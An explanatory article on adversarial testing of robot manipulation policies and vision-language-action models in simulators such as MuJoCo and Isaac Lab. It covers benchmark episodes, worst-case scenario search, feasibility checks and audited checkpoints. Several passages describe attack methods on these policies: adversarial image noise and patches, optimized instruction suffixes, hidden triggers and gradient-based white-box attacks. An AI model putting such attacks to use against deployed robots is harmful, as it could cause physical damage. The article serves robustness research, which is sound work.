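# Adversarial Robustness Testing of Robotic Manipulation Policies in Simulation

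## What is an adversarial test of a robot policy?

In an adversarial test of a robotic manipulation policy, researchers deliberately change a simulated task to find conditions in which the policy fails. A *policy* is a robot controller that maps camera images and the robot's own state to motion commands. It learns this mapping from data, often recorded human demonstrations. Many current policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are built on a pretrained vision-language model and take a written instruction along with the images. Researchers run these tests mostly on tabletop tasks such as pick-and-place, stacking and insertion, in physics simulators such as MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Isaac Lab.

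Much of the work builds on one benchmark of 130 simulated tasks, which *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced to study how well a robot keeps old skills while it learns new ones. The benchmark has since become a standard test for VLAs.

### One episode, from reset to verdict

In all ten tasks of the LIBERO-Spatial suite, the robot has to put a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and only the instruction specifies which one to take, such as the bowl next to the plate.

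A text file defines the task. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes what the file contains: the instruction, the furniture and movable objects, the region where each object may start, and the goal as a list of conditions. The regions are small. In Liu and colleagues' example file for a kitchen task, the bowl starts somewhere in a square 5 cm wide, always at the same angle.

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user uryzhpi has posted a copy of the evaluation script of Physical Intelligence, the company that develops the π0 family of VLAs. The script resets the simulator, loads a stored initial state and sends ten idle commands to give the objects time to settle after the simulator drops them into the scene. It then takes one image from a camera overlooking the scene and one from a wrist camera, and scales both to 224 by 224 pixels. The policy receives these images, the text of the instruction,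 and eight numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and fingers, but not the coordinates of the bowl.

The policy returns a *chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. The script executes five of them, discards the rest and queries the policy again with new images. *PhaseLoRA* (2026) uses the same interval, with chunks of ten. Each action is seven numbers between −1 and 1. Three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. According to *FreeSpeed* (2026), LIBERO's controller clips each of the six motion numbers to that range and scales it to a shift of at most 5 cm or a rotation of at most 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The controller takes 20 commands per second, according to *SkillWeaver* (2026), so the arm moves for a quarter of a second before the policy gets its next pair of images. Each action spans several shorter physics steps, such as 12 steps of 1/120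 second in the simulated robot hands of *GOTT* (2026).

After every control step, LIBERO checks whether the simulator's state meets the goal, which here is that the bowl is on the plate. It doesn't check how the bowl got there. RoboVerse, a simulation platform with its own port of the benchmark, defines "on" as above the plate, in contact with it and horizontally aligned. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) notes that the episode ends as a success as soon as the goal is met, even if actions from the current chunk remain.

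An episode ends as a failure if the policy doesn't reach the goal within a step limit. This limit varies between test harnesses, so a slow policy can fail in one and pass in another. Physical Intelligence's script allows 220 steps for this suite, or 11 seconds of simulated time; the longest training demonstration has 193 steps. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 600. The example configurations in *LIBERO Evaluation*, a documentation page for the robot-learning library RLinf, allow 240 or 480.

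One such run is a *rollout* or *episode*, and the *success rate* is the share of rollouts that pass the check. Physical Intelligence's script runs 50 rollouts per task, or 500 for the suite. The *LIBERO* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's robotics library, LeRobot, recommends 10 per task, so a single rollout changes a task's rate by ten percentage points. The same page recommends averaging over three random seeds because rates vary by a few percent between them. The result applies to one *checkpoint*, a saved set of trained weights, rather than to every version of a model, because developers fine-tune the same model on different data.

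### Four kinds of test

Liu and colleagues define a task as a distribution of initial states and a goal predicate that returns 1 when a state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The published benchmark changes neither. Its success rate estimates average performance over start states much like those in the demonstrations, so it doesn't show how the policy performs when a bowl starts 20 cm further left.

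**Random variation** widens the distribution. The tester draws a new bowl position, lamp position or table colour for every rollout. Developers call this *domain randomization* and use it mostly in training. As a test, it still measures an average, but over a range that someone chose, so the same policy can get a different score if the tester doubles that range. Kim (2026), in the single-author company report *ROBOGATE*, also criticizes uniform sampling for using many of its rollouts on scenes that are trivially easy or trivially hard.

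**A fixed set of designed perturbations** measures a policy's sensitivity to chosen factors, such as the camera angle or the wording of the instruction, by changing them by chosen amounts. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy's expected reward under nominal conditions with its expected reward when one factor *f* has changed. Because every policy faces the same set, the results are comparable across policies. However, the set misses failures that need a combination of two factors it doesn't include, and developers can train on it once it is public.

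**A search for the worst case** targets one policy and uses the outcomes of earlier rollouts to choose the next scene. Researchers often call this *red teaming*, after the military practice of having a team play the enemy to find holes in a plan. The purpose is to find out whether the allowed range contains a scene in which the policy fails. One reproducible failure proves that it does. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that no such scene exists, because the search may have been poor. The share of failures among the scenes visited also doesn't estimate how often the policy would fail in use, because the scenes were chosen to make it fail.

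Strictly, an *adversarial scenario* is one that a tester chose because it makes a given policy fail, but usage is often looser. Kim, for example, calls one group of scenarios adversarial even though they belong to a fixed suite that every policy is tested on.

### The search as a formula

The worst-case search has a compact general form:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\,\theta)}\left[L(\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\theta) = 1$$

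Here θ is the list of numbers that describes one scenario. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), θ has 25 entries: the horizontal positions of the objects, the pose of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the table background and of reflections. Θ is the set of values that the tester allows. π is the policy, which stays the same throughout, and τ is the trajectory, the record of states and actions in one rollout. 𝔼 is the average over repeated rollouts in the same scenario, which can vary because both the policy and the simulation can be random. In practice, testers estimate this average from a few rollouts; Zhao and colleagues use four.

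L is the quantity the tester wants to increase. If L is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, as in Zhao and colleagues, its average is the failure rate. L can also measure harm, as when *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maximizes a count of unsafe events such as collisions. An arm can complete its task and still cause harm, for example by knocking over a glass while delivering a bowl. Papers on attacks therefore report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of rollouts in which the tester's intended effect occurs, not one minus the policy's success rate.

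F(θ) = 1 means that the scenario is *feasible*: some controller could still do the task. Without this condition, the problem has worthless solutions, such as putting the bowl out of reach. Every controller would fail there, so the failure is not evidence of a weakness in the one being tested. Infeasible scenarios are easy to include. The ranges in Kim's report cover objects up to 12 cm across, but one of the robots is a Franka Panda with a parallel-jaw gripper, whose standard hand opens to about 8 cm, too narrow for a 12 cm ball. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) deliberately places obstacles to cover as much as possible of the space in which the arm could complete the task. It tests classical motion planners, and a failure there may mean only that no free path was left.

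For the test to be fair, "some controller" must mean one with the same information as the policy. If the bowl stands behind a cereal box, a controller with the bowl's coordinates could perhaps still fetch it, but one that works from the same two cameras as the policy could not know where to reach. The instruction must also remain true of the scene. Once the search has moved the bowl to the far side of the table, "the bowl next to the plate" no longer describes it.

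Papers state the feasibility condition in different ways. Zhang and colleagues require the tested policy's expected task reward to stay above a threshold. Read literally, this excludes scenes in which the policy mostly fails, which is much stricter than requiring feasibility. Their procedure relies on a weaker argument, that changing only the pose of one added object leaves a harmless way to do the task. Zhao and colleagues give a scene a score of zero if the policy fails in all its rollouts. One success shows that the scene is feasible, but this rule excludes feasible scenes in which the policy always fails, and these may be the most serious. It can also exclude scenes in which the policy usually fails. With four rollouts, a scene with a true failure rate of 90% has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of scoring zero. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026) avoids this with a check that does not depend on the tested policy.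 It counts a test condition only if a reference replay succeeds in it.

### Where a change enters, and who makes it

A *perturbation* is any controlled change to the episode, and the bowl task has six places for one.

| Place | Example | Visible in the camera images? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | another bowl position, an added cup, a shifted lamp or camera | yes |
| Object | a bowl with a different rim | usually |
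| Physics | a heavier or more slippery bowl | not before the arm touches it |
| Image | altered pixels after rendering | yes, but nothing in the scene has changed |
| Instruction | the same request in other words | no |
| Executed action | noise or delay between command and motion | only through its effects |

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) slightly deforms the object's shape. Kim varies friction, mass and centre of mass, and also adds errors of up to 0.04 radians to the robot's joint positions, so the arm does not go exactly where the controller sends it. *LIBERO-Dynamic* keeps the scene running while the policy computes, so each action arrives late. Changes to the image, unlike the others, leave the physical task exactly as feasible as it was, but a change that erases the bowl from both images amounts to hiding it.

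Most of these changes could happen by accident, as when somebody bumps the camera or buys new bowls. For accidents, frequency matters, because a failure that needs one exact combination of lamp angle and bowl position may never occur in a real kitchen. A deliberate attacker, however, can choose that combination. Θ should then describe what the attacker can do given limited access and the risk of detection, not what is likely. Zhang and colleagues list earlier attacks of this kind, including imperceptible image noise, adversarial patches, optimized strings at the end of the instruction, and hidden triggers that set off a chosen behaviour. Their own method places one risky object where the arm is going to work, which could also happen by accident, and does not tamper with the camera feed or the instruction.

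The tester's access to the policy also matters. With *white-box* access, the tester has the weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to move the action furthest from the correct one. Anyone who downloads a public checkpoint has this access. With *black-box* access, the tester can only supply inputs and record outputs. Physical Intelligence's evaluation script works this way, sending observations to a server and getting actions back.

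Gradients help less when the change is to the scene, because θ affects the pixels through the physics engine and the renderer, and the usual versions of both are not differentiable. Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both search without gradients. Zhao and colleagues still need more than black-box access, because they read the activations just before the policy's action decoder to tell whether two scenes put the policy into different internal states.

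### Why researchers test in simulation

A search needs many rollouts. With the settings of Zhao and colleagues, one round evaluates eight scenes four times each. On a real table, someone would have to rearrange the objects, the lamp and the camera for every scene, and Majumdar and colleagues say hardware tests of this kind are often prohibitively expensive. Kim reports 30,000 simulated episodes in under 14 hours on one workstation. A simulated arm can also hit things without breaking them, and a tester can rerun the same scene with a different policy.

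Majumdar and colleagues note that, for policies that work from camera images, building an accurate simulator of a new environment can take months of human effort. Simulated tests are also not always exactly repeatable. According to a comment in Physical Intelligence's script, the random seed seems to affect object positions even when the initial state is fixed. Hugging Face says that LeRobot's faster reset option can slightly change the camera images and the policy's results.

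Simulators only approximate physics, especially the contacts involved in grasping and placing. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents stored LIBERO start states in which objects overlap the surface beneath them, so MuJoCo throws them upward before the robot touches anything.

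## How is a test scenario built in MuJoCo or Isaac Lab?

The *physics engine*, the part of a simulator that computes forces and motion, determines how objects that start out overlapping behave. Most benchmarks for tabletop manipulation use either Google DeepMind's MuJoCo or NVIDIA's PhysX. Software built on top of the engine usually supplies the robots, cameras and controllers.

| Benchmark | Software layer | Physics engine |
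|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, RoboCasa, robomimic | robosuite | MuJoCo |
| ManiSkill, RoboTwin | SAPIEN | PhysX |
| RoboDojo, RoboLab | Isaac Sim | PhysX |

These pairings come from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, except for robomimic, a collection of demonstrations and training code for robosuite tasks. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, and some need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack.

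Isaac Lab is NVIDIA's open-source framework for training and testing robot policies, and it normally runs on NVIDIA's simulator, Isaac Sim. NVIDIA announced the general release of Isaac Lab 3.0 on 21 October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough* (2026). NVIDIA and the company Lightwheel have also developed Isaac Lab-Arena, an extension for evaluating policies. It lets testers assemble benchmarks from reusable parts and run many scenes at once. O’Shei (2026) reports in *RoboDojo brings bimanual tasks to Isaac Lab* that NVIDIA has added RoboDojo to it.

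Tests in Isaac Lab no longer all use the same physics engine. Version 3.0 lets users switch between PhysX and Newton, a newer open-source engine, as *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) explains. Newton's default solver in Isaac Lab is MuJoCo-Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's *Physics Backends*, a documentation page from before the general release, lists PhysX as the stable default and the Newton integration as beta. NVIDIA's *Evaluation in Arena* recommends Newton for checkpoints trained with Newton. Running such a checkpoint on PhysX would change the physics of every scene, including those the tester meant to leave unchanged.

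### Soft and hard contacts

MuJoCo treats a contact as a soft constraint. It pushes overlapping bodies apart gradually, with a default time constant of 20 ms, or ten physics steps in LIBERO. PhysX treats a contact as a hard constraint and tries to remove the whole overlap within one step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. In RoboTwin a step lasts 4 ms, so removing a 20 mm overlap in one step means moving the object at 5 m/s.

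*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* compares the two engines on the same scene. With no robot present, its authors placed a can at 300 resting poses inside a basket and recorded how each engine removed the overlap between them. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm. With RoboTwin's settings, PhysX threw it in 91% of the poses, and MuJoCo with its default settings in 5%. The settings mattered about as much as the engine, however. With a time constant of 8 ms, MuJoCo threw the can in 42% of the poses, and PhysX never threw it when the authors capped the separation speed at 0.1 m/s. (Some of the overlaps that PhysX reports in such baskets don't exist, which a later section takes up.)

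MuJoCo's soft contacts can let a grasped object creep slowly out of the fingers even when friction should hold it, which matters if the test makes the object heavier. Insertion tasks also depend on the collision shapes. Simulators often replace a detailed mesh with a few convex pieces, which can narrow or close a hole. For tight-fitting parts such as connectors, NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* presents a method that instead computes collisions from the distance to the object's surface.

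### Time steps, images and parallel scenes

LIBERO and RoboCasa advance the physics in steps of 2 ms. LIBERO takes 20 commands per second, so one action, or control step, spans 25 physics steps. The difference between the two kinds of step matters most for disturbances. For example, a 5 N push on a free 100 g cube adds 0.1 m/s to its speed if it lasts one physics step, and 2.5 m/s if it lasts one control step. MuJoCo also keeps applying an external force until the tester's code clears it, so a push meant to be brief can last for the rest of the episode.

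The simulator renders camera images at the slower control rate or below it. MuJoCo's built-in renderer draws simple shading and shadows but doesn't simulate light bouncing between surfaces. Isaac Sim's RTX renderer traces light rays, so moving a lamp there can also change reflections. NVIDIA lists a third renderer for scenes that run on Newton. Changing the engine may change the images as well as the physics, so a tester has to hold the renderer constant to tell which one caused a failure.

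LIBERO usually runs one scene per process, while Isaac Lab can run thousands of copies of a scene on one GPU, each with its own masses, positions and lights. According to Docca, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton reached up to 2.5 times the training throughput of Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX on a dexterous manipulation task that uses camera images. This is NVIDIA's own figure for training. A test of a large VLA may gain much less, because the policy's network also has to process the images from every copy.

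### Writing a change into the scene

The tester first chooses the parameters and their ranges. Even a modest change to a range can determine the result. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used two fixed settings for each kind of change, such as two camera shifts. The VLA π0.5 had a success rate 35.6 percentage points higher under one camera shift than under the other.

The tester's code then needs a place in the simulator to set each parameter. MuJoCo stores the fixed properties of a scene in a structure called `mjModel` and its current state in `mjData`. Isaac Lab splits the description of an environment into *managers* for observations, actions, rewards and events, as NVIDIA's *R²D²* explains. The event manager changes the parameters through *event terms*, each of which specifies a function, the ranges of its parameters and when it runs.

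| Parameter | MuJoCo field | Isaac Lab 2 event function |
|---|---|---|
| Object pose | `qpos` (in `mjData`) | `reset_root_state_uniform` |
| Mass | `body_mass`, `body_inertia` | `randomize_rigid_body_mass` |
| Friction | `geom_friction` | `randomize_rigid_body_material` |
| Lamp | `light_pos`, `light_diffuse` | custom function |
| Camera pose | `cam_pos`, `cam_quat` | custom function |
| External force | `xfrc_applied` (in `mjData`) | `apply_external_force_torque` |

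Distractors, objects that play no part in the task, are harder to add. MuJoCo fixes the number of bodies when it compiles the model, so testers either compile a new model for each scene or include spare objects out of view and move them onto the table when needed.

To change an object's starting position in LIBERO, a tester has to edit the `:regions` entry of the task file, which is written in a format called BDDL, and also generate new initial states. The usual evaluation loads a stored initial state, which overwrites the position set in the file, so editing only the file repeats the original test. Loading a stored state doesn't affect changes to mass and friction, because the state doesn't include them. But a full reset in robosuite rebuilds the model from its description, so the tester has to set mass and friction again after every full reset.

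Some values also depend on each other. If a tester doubles `body_mass` in MuJoCo without changing `body_inertia`, the object becomes harder to lift but no harder to turn. Isaac Lab's mass function recomputes the inertia by default. After a mass change in MuJoCo, calling `mj_setConst` updates the quantities that the engine derived from the old mass.

An Isaac Lab event term can change the scene before the simulation starts, once at start-up, at each reset, or at intervals during the episode. Some properties, such as an object's size, can only change before the simulation starts. An object's pose usually changes at reset, so the policy's first image already shows the altered scene.

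Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead change the scene after the robot has begun to act. They run every case twice, with the same initial state and the same random seed for the policy. In the first run nothing changes. The second run replays the recorded actions of the first until the gripper comes close to a chosen object. The code then makes one change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle, and the policy continues in the changed scene. Two separate rollouts could diverge before the change, but the replay keeps the runs identical up to that point, so any difference in outcome comes from the change or from what followed it.

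In this design, a policy that never gets near the object never triggers the change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues include such cases in the success rate and separately report the share of cases that reached the trigger and the share in which the policy received a new image afterwards. These shares ranged from 87.7% to 96.6% across the policies.

Before the policy acts, the tester should read the changed values back from the simulator. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for Isaac Sim 6.2 describe a fix for a Newton integration bug that could drop a substep or values the user had written when the number of substeps was even. If a write is lost, the scene stays unperturbed, and the log will show a success as robustness to a change that never happened.

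Testers can also start from ready-made attack scenarios. The security company VicOne has released a free Isaac Sim extension that the company says shows how manipulated camera inputs or hijacked commands would affect a developer's robot (The Robot Report, *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension*, 2026).

### Running and recording the test

A fixed seed gives every policy the same scenes, but it isn't always enough to reproduce an episode exactly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* finds that PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch. Trajectories that start from a restored state drift apart by millimetres to centimetres, which can turn a good grasp into a miss. The paper therefore rebuilds the scene from its seed and replays every motor command from the first physics step, which reproduces the original episode bit for bit.

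Such a replay needs some values that a tester might not think to record. For instance, RoboTwin's success checks read the commanded gripper opening, so the replay has to restore that too. In LIBERO, robosuite 1.4 recomputes the dynamics before each step, which changes the solver's starting guess.

Recording everything is slow. A recorder built for SAPIEN adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time to each physics step. An episode of 15 simulated seconds has 3,750 steps of 4 ms, so recording it adds about 28 to 44 seconds. It is faster to log only the seed, the parameter values, the motor commands and the versions of the checkpoint, engine and renderer for every episode, then replay the suspicious episodes with full recording.

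### A stacking test with four parameters

In robosuite's Stack task, an arm has to put a red cube with 4 cm edges on a green cube with 5 cm edges. The following test, which is an illustration and not a published benchmark, varies four things and keeps the rest fixed. The red cube always starts 12 cm closer to the robot than the green one, so the two can't overlap.

| Parameter | Range | Reason for the range |
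|---|---|---|
| Sideways position of the green cube | −15 to +15 cm | robosuite's own range is ±8 cm |
| Mass of the red cube | 40 to 500 g | roughly softwood to steel |
| Friction between red cube and fingers | 0.3 to 1.0 | slippery to grippy |
| Camera angle around the table | −10° to +10° | a bumped camera stand |

A grid over four parameters with five values each has 5⁴ = 625 scenes. Running each scene four times, to separate bad luck from a real weakness, takes 2,500 rollouts. With ten values per parameter, it would take 40,000. Each additional parameter would multiply these totals by five and ten, respectively.

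*Latin hypercube sampling* lets the tester choose the number of scenes regardless of how many parameters vary. For 50 scenes, the tester divides each parameter's range into 50 equal slices, uses each slice once, and combines the slices of different parameters at random. Four rollouts per scene make 200 rollouts, and each parameter still takes 50 different values, compared with five on the grid.

A Latin hypercube covers combinations of parameters less thoroughly than the grid. Suppose the policy fails only when the cube is in both the heaviest fifth of its range and the most slippery fifth. The grid has 25 scenes with that combination, while the Latin hypercube has two on average and about an 8% chance of having none. If the camera must also be in the last fifth of its range for the policy to fail, the grid still has five such scenes, but the Latin hypercube has none about two times in three.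 The Latin hypercube is good for estimating an average or finding out which single parameter matters, but finding a rare combination requires a denser sample or a search.

When two surfaces touch, MuJoCo by default uses the larger of their two friction coefficients, and Isaac Lab with PhysX uses the average. If the fingers have a coefficient of 1.0 and the tester gives the cube 0.3, the contact gets 1.0 in MuJoCo and 0.65 in Isaac Lab. Varying the cube's friction below 1.0 would therefore have no effect on the grasp in MuJoCo. The tester can prevent this by giving the cube a higher `geom_priority` than the fingers, which makes MuJoCo use the cube's value.

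The gripper must still be able to lift the heaviest and most slippery cube. Two fingers, each pressing with force *F*, can hold a cube of mass *m* if 2μ*F* ≥ *mg*, where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For 500 g and μ = 0.3, each finger must press with at least 8.2 N, and somewhat more while the arm accelerates. The Franka hand can supply 70 N, but the simulated gripper has its own force limit, which may be lower, so the tester should check that limit rather than the data sheet.

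Finally, the test needs a success check. The one in robosuite requires the centre of the red cube to be more than 4 cm above the table, the cubes to touch, and the gripper not to hold the red cube. A red cube at rest on the green one has its centre at 7 cm, and robosuite applies this check at a single instant, so a cube that is already sliding off can pass. A stricter check would require the centre to stay between 6.5 and 7.5 cm, with the cubes in contact, the gripper clear of both, and both cubes slower than 1 cm/s, for ten control steps in a row. Those steps last half a second, which is long enough for most unstable stacks to fall. The episode must then continue after the first apparent success.

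### Checking that the task can still be done

The grip force formula covers one way a scene can be infeasible. Testers have several checks for the others, but none is complete.

The check that needs the least computation is to inspect the scene before the policy runs. When they change a scene's geometry, Zhang, Jin and colleagues test whether each object is supported, within the workspace, visible and free of collisions. A tester can check visibility by rendering each object in its own flat colour and counting the target's pixels. These checks remove clearly broken scenes, but they don't prove that the arm can reach around an obstacle and lift the object.

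Discarding the broken scenes also leaves scenes that are easier on average, because crowded layouts fail a collision check more often than sparse ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues limit this effect by replacing an invalid case with another that has the same source category, kind of change and setting. They also choose cases without looking at how any policy performed. Zhao and colleagues, whose search the previous section introduced, repair invalid layouts instead of discarding them.

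A stronger check is to have another controller do the task. RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration on each seed and scores the policy only on seeds where the demonstration succeeds. A success shows that the arm can physically complete the task in that scene. However, the script uses the objects' exact positions, so its success doesn't show that the camera images contain enough information to do the task.

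A failed demonstration proves even less than a successful one. On one RoboTwin task, placing a can in a basket, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* examines 22 seeds that the benchmark had skipped because the demonstration failed. In 16 of them, the simulator had ejected an object. With a limit on the separation speed, 13 of the replayed demonstrations succeeded. The filter had therefore removed scenes in which the script worked but the simulated physics failed, and the reported success rate did not show that they had been removed.

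Human review can catch problems that a script misses, such as an instruction that no longer matches the scene. The reviewer should see the same images as the policy. Ideally, the reviewer also operates the simulated arm using only those images, because a success shows that they contain enough information for the task. Human review is too slow for thousands of scenes, so some developers automate it. Einsia AI (2026) says in a press release that it built 10,807 Isaac Sim tasks with reference solutions and had an AI agent check replays and state logs. The agent rejects tasks in which objects pass through each other, jump to another place or trigger a false success. The press release is not independent evidence of how many bad tasks the agent misses.

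### Why the simulator gives no gradient for appearance

Even with white-box access, a tester can compute gradients only back to the pixels. To find the most harmful colour pattern for a bowl, the tester would also need to know how each point on the bowl's surface affects the pixels, but the usual renderers return only the finished image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tex3D* that MuJoCo and similar simulators provide no way to compute gradients from the policy's action back to an object's appearance.

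This rules out direct gradient optimization of textures, lamps and camera positions through the unmodified simulator. Attacks on the image are still possible because the tester changes the pixels after rendering. The limitation also does not protect a policy against altered objects. To obtain gradients, Chen and colleagues draw the object with a second renderer that supplies them.

NVIDIA lists the Newton physics engine as differentiable, but such an engine gives derivatives of motion, for instance with respect to a force, and not of an image with respect to a texture. Contact also makes gradients less useful. A small change in friction can make a firm grasp slip, and near that point the gradient is of little use for predicting what happens on the other side.

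## Which public policies and checkpoints are tested?

Gradient attacks and long searches are easiest when testers can run the policy on their own computers. Most published audits therefore use policies with publicly available weights, or small ones that the testers can train themselves. These policies differ in how they turn an observation into an action, which partly determines which tests suit them.

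### Small imitation policies

*Behaviour cloning* trains a network to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attack five versions of it in simulation. The plain version minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions, so it does badly when demonstrators solved the same problem in different ways. If half of them went around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of their actions leads straight into it.

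The other four versions can represent more than one option. LSTM-GMM has a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, and outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so left and right can each have their own peak. Implicit behaviour cloning learns to score actions and then searches for the one with the best score. VQ-BET, a transformer, chooses from a learned codebook of actions. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in a series of steps:

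$$a_{t-1} = \alpha\,\bigl(a_t - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(s, a_t, t)\bigr) + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here *s* is the observation, ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise left in the action *a_t*, and α, γ and σ are set in advance. Different starting noise can lead to the left or right of the obstacle.

ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) predicts a chunk of actions in one pass. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) tests ACT, with about 52 million parameters, and a plain behaviour cloning network with about 2 million. Such policies usually learn a single task and take no written instruction, so a tester can change the scene, the images or the physics but has no instruction to reword.

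### VLAs that emit action tokens

OpenVLA is an open-source model with 7 billion parameters. It scales each number in an action to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 256 bins, and has its language model predict the bin as it would a word (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *VLANeXt Family*). If the range corresponds to LIBERO's maximum shift of 5 cm in either direction, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide, so rounding alone should rarely make a grasp fail. OpenVLA predicts one action per query, so it gets new images after every action.

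π0-FAST also predicts tokens one after another. According to Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the company's collection of open models, it uses an action tokenizer called FAST. The tokenizer compresses a whole chunk of actions into a short sequence of tokens, in much the same way as image compression stores a picture as a few frequencies.

### VLAs that regress continuous chunks

OpenVLA-OFT replaces OpenVLA's tokens with continuous numbers and predicts a chunk of actions at once. Its developers trained it with an L1 loss, the absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026, *Is Success All You Need?*). Apart from small numerical differences between computers, the same images and instruction always produce the same chunk, which makes failures easier to reproduce. However, like plain behaviour cloning, the policy can produce only one chunk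 where demonstrations disagree. VLA-Adapter, a much smaller model, also predicts actions by regression.

### Flow-matching VLAs

Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7, Hugging Face's SmolVLA and the VLANeXt model of Wu and colleagues all use *flow matching*. Like Diffusion Policy, they start from noise, but the network learns a direction of travel from the noise to the action. During training, the developer mixes a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise ε:

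$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The network v_θ sees the mixture, the value of τ and the observation *o*, and learns to predict *A* − ε. When the policy runs, it starts with pure noise at τ = 0 and takes *N* small steps:

$$A_{\tau + 1/N} = A_\tau + \tfrac{1}{N}\, v_\theta(A_\tau, \tau, o)$$

π0.5 takes ten such steps per chunk, according to *Pi0.5 (flow matching) · LIBERO (100k)*, a third-party model page on Hugging Face. *VFlash* (2026) uses four. Since new noise gives a new chunk, a flow-matching policy can succeed and fail in exactly the same scene. The tester has to repeat the rollout or fix the seed of the noise as well as that of the simulator.

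It's unclear how much the choice of mechanism affects the success rate. An early version of Wu and colleagues' model scored 85.4% on LIBERO-Spatial with regression, 80.0% with flow matching and 74.6% with binned tokens. In five later, stronger versions, removing flow matching lowered the average over four LIBERO suites by 1.0 to 4.4 points. *MINERVA* (2026), which builds policies of 0.5 to 10 million parameters for LIBERO, found no detectable advantage of flow matching over L1 regression across three training seeds.

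### World action models

A *world action model* predicts future video together with its actions. Learning how a scene will look a moment later is meant to help the model choose better motions. LingBot-VA is the main example in the audits. Wu and colleagues built another, VLANeXt-WAM, on a pretrained video generator with 5 billion parameters. When they added image prediction as a side task to an ordinary VLA, training required nearly three times the resources.

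The predicted video could help a tester understand why the policy failed. If the can misses the basket but the video shows it landing inside, the policy's prediction was wrong. If the video also shows a miss, the prediction was right but the choice of action was poor.

### Grasp predictors and state-based policies

A grasp predictor such as Contact-GraspNet converts a depth image into a cloud of 3D points and proposes gripper poses, each with a score. A separate motion planner then moves the arm. When such a system fails, the tester has to find out whether the proposed grasp was bad or the planner couldn't get the arm to it.

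Policies for insertion and drawer opening often come from reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error on a reward instead of copying demonstrations. Many are *state-based*, meaning they read object positions directly from the simulator and use no camera. Changing the lighting or the instruction can't affect them. Useful tests change the friction or the shape of the part, or add an error to the reported positions. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* tests changes in shape.

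### Where the weights are and who has tested them

The table lists policies that appear in more than one audit. Two of the datasets come from real robots: DROID, a large collection of demonstrations with Franka arms, and data from ALOHA, a low-cost two-arm setup. ModelScope is a Chinese site for sharing models.

| Model | Size | Public weights | Fine-tuning data of public checkpoints | Audited on |
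|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 52M | Hugging Face, for a few tasks | one task each | robosuite (Sagar and Senanayake) |
| OpenVLA | 7B | Hugging Face | one LIBERO suite each | LIBERO (Zhang and colleagues), robosuite (Sagar and Senanayake) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7B | Hugging Face | one LIBERO suite each, or all four | LIBERO (Zhang and colleagues, Higham and colleagues) |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5B backbone | Hugging Face | one LIBERO suite each | LIBERO (Zhang and colleagues) |
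| π0 | about 3B | Physical Intelligence's cloud storage | DROID, ALOHA; LIBERO from third parties | LIBERO (Zhang and colleagues) |
| π0.5 | about 3B | Physical Intelligence's cloud storage | LIBERO, DROID | LIBERO (Zhang and colleagues, Higham and colleagues, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3B | Hugging Face | base weights, for users to fine-tune | robosuite (Sagar and Senanayake) |
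| VLANeXt | 2.5B | Hugging Face | LIBERO suites, DROID | LIBERO (Higham and colleagues) |
| LingBot-VA | about 5B | ModelScope | RoboTwin | RoboTwin (*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*) |

Only the RoboTwin audit in the table used PhysX. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* covers more models than the table shows. It runs HyVLA on RoboTwin, and XR-1 on RoboCasa and RoboDojo, with a different XR-1 checkpoint for each. It also runs eight models on seven RoboDojo tasks. All eight models also have real-robot results.

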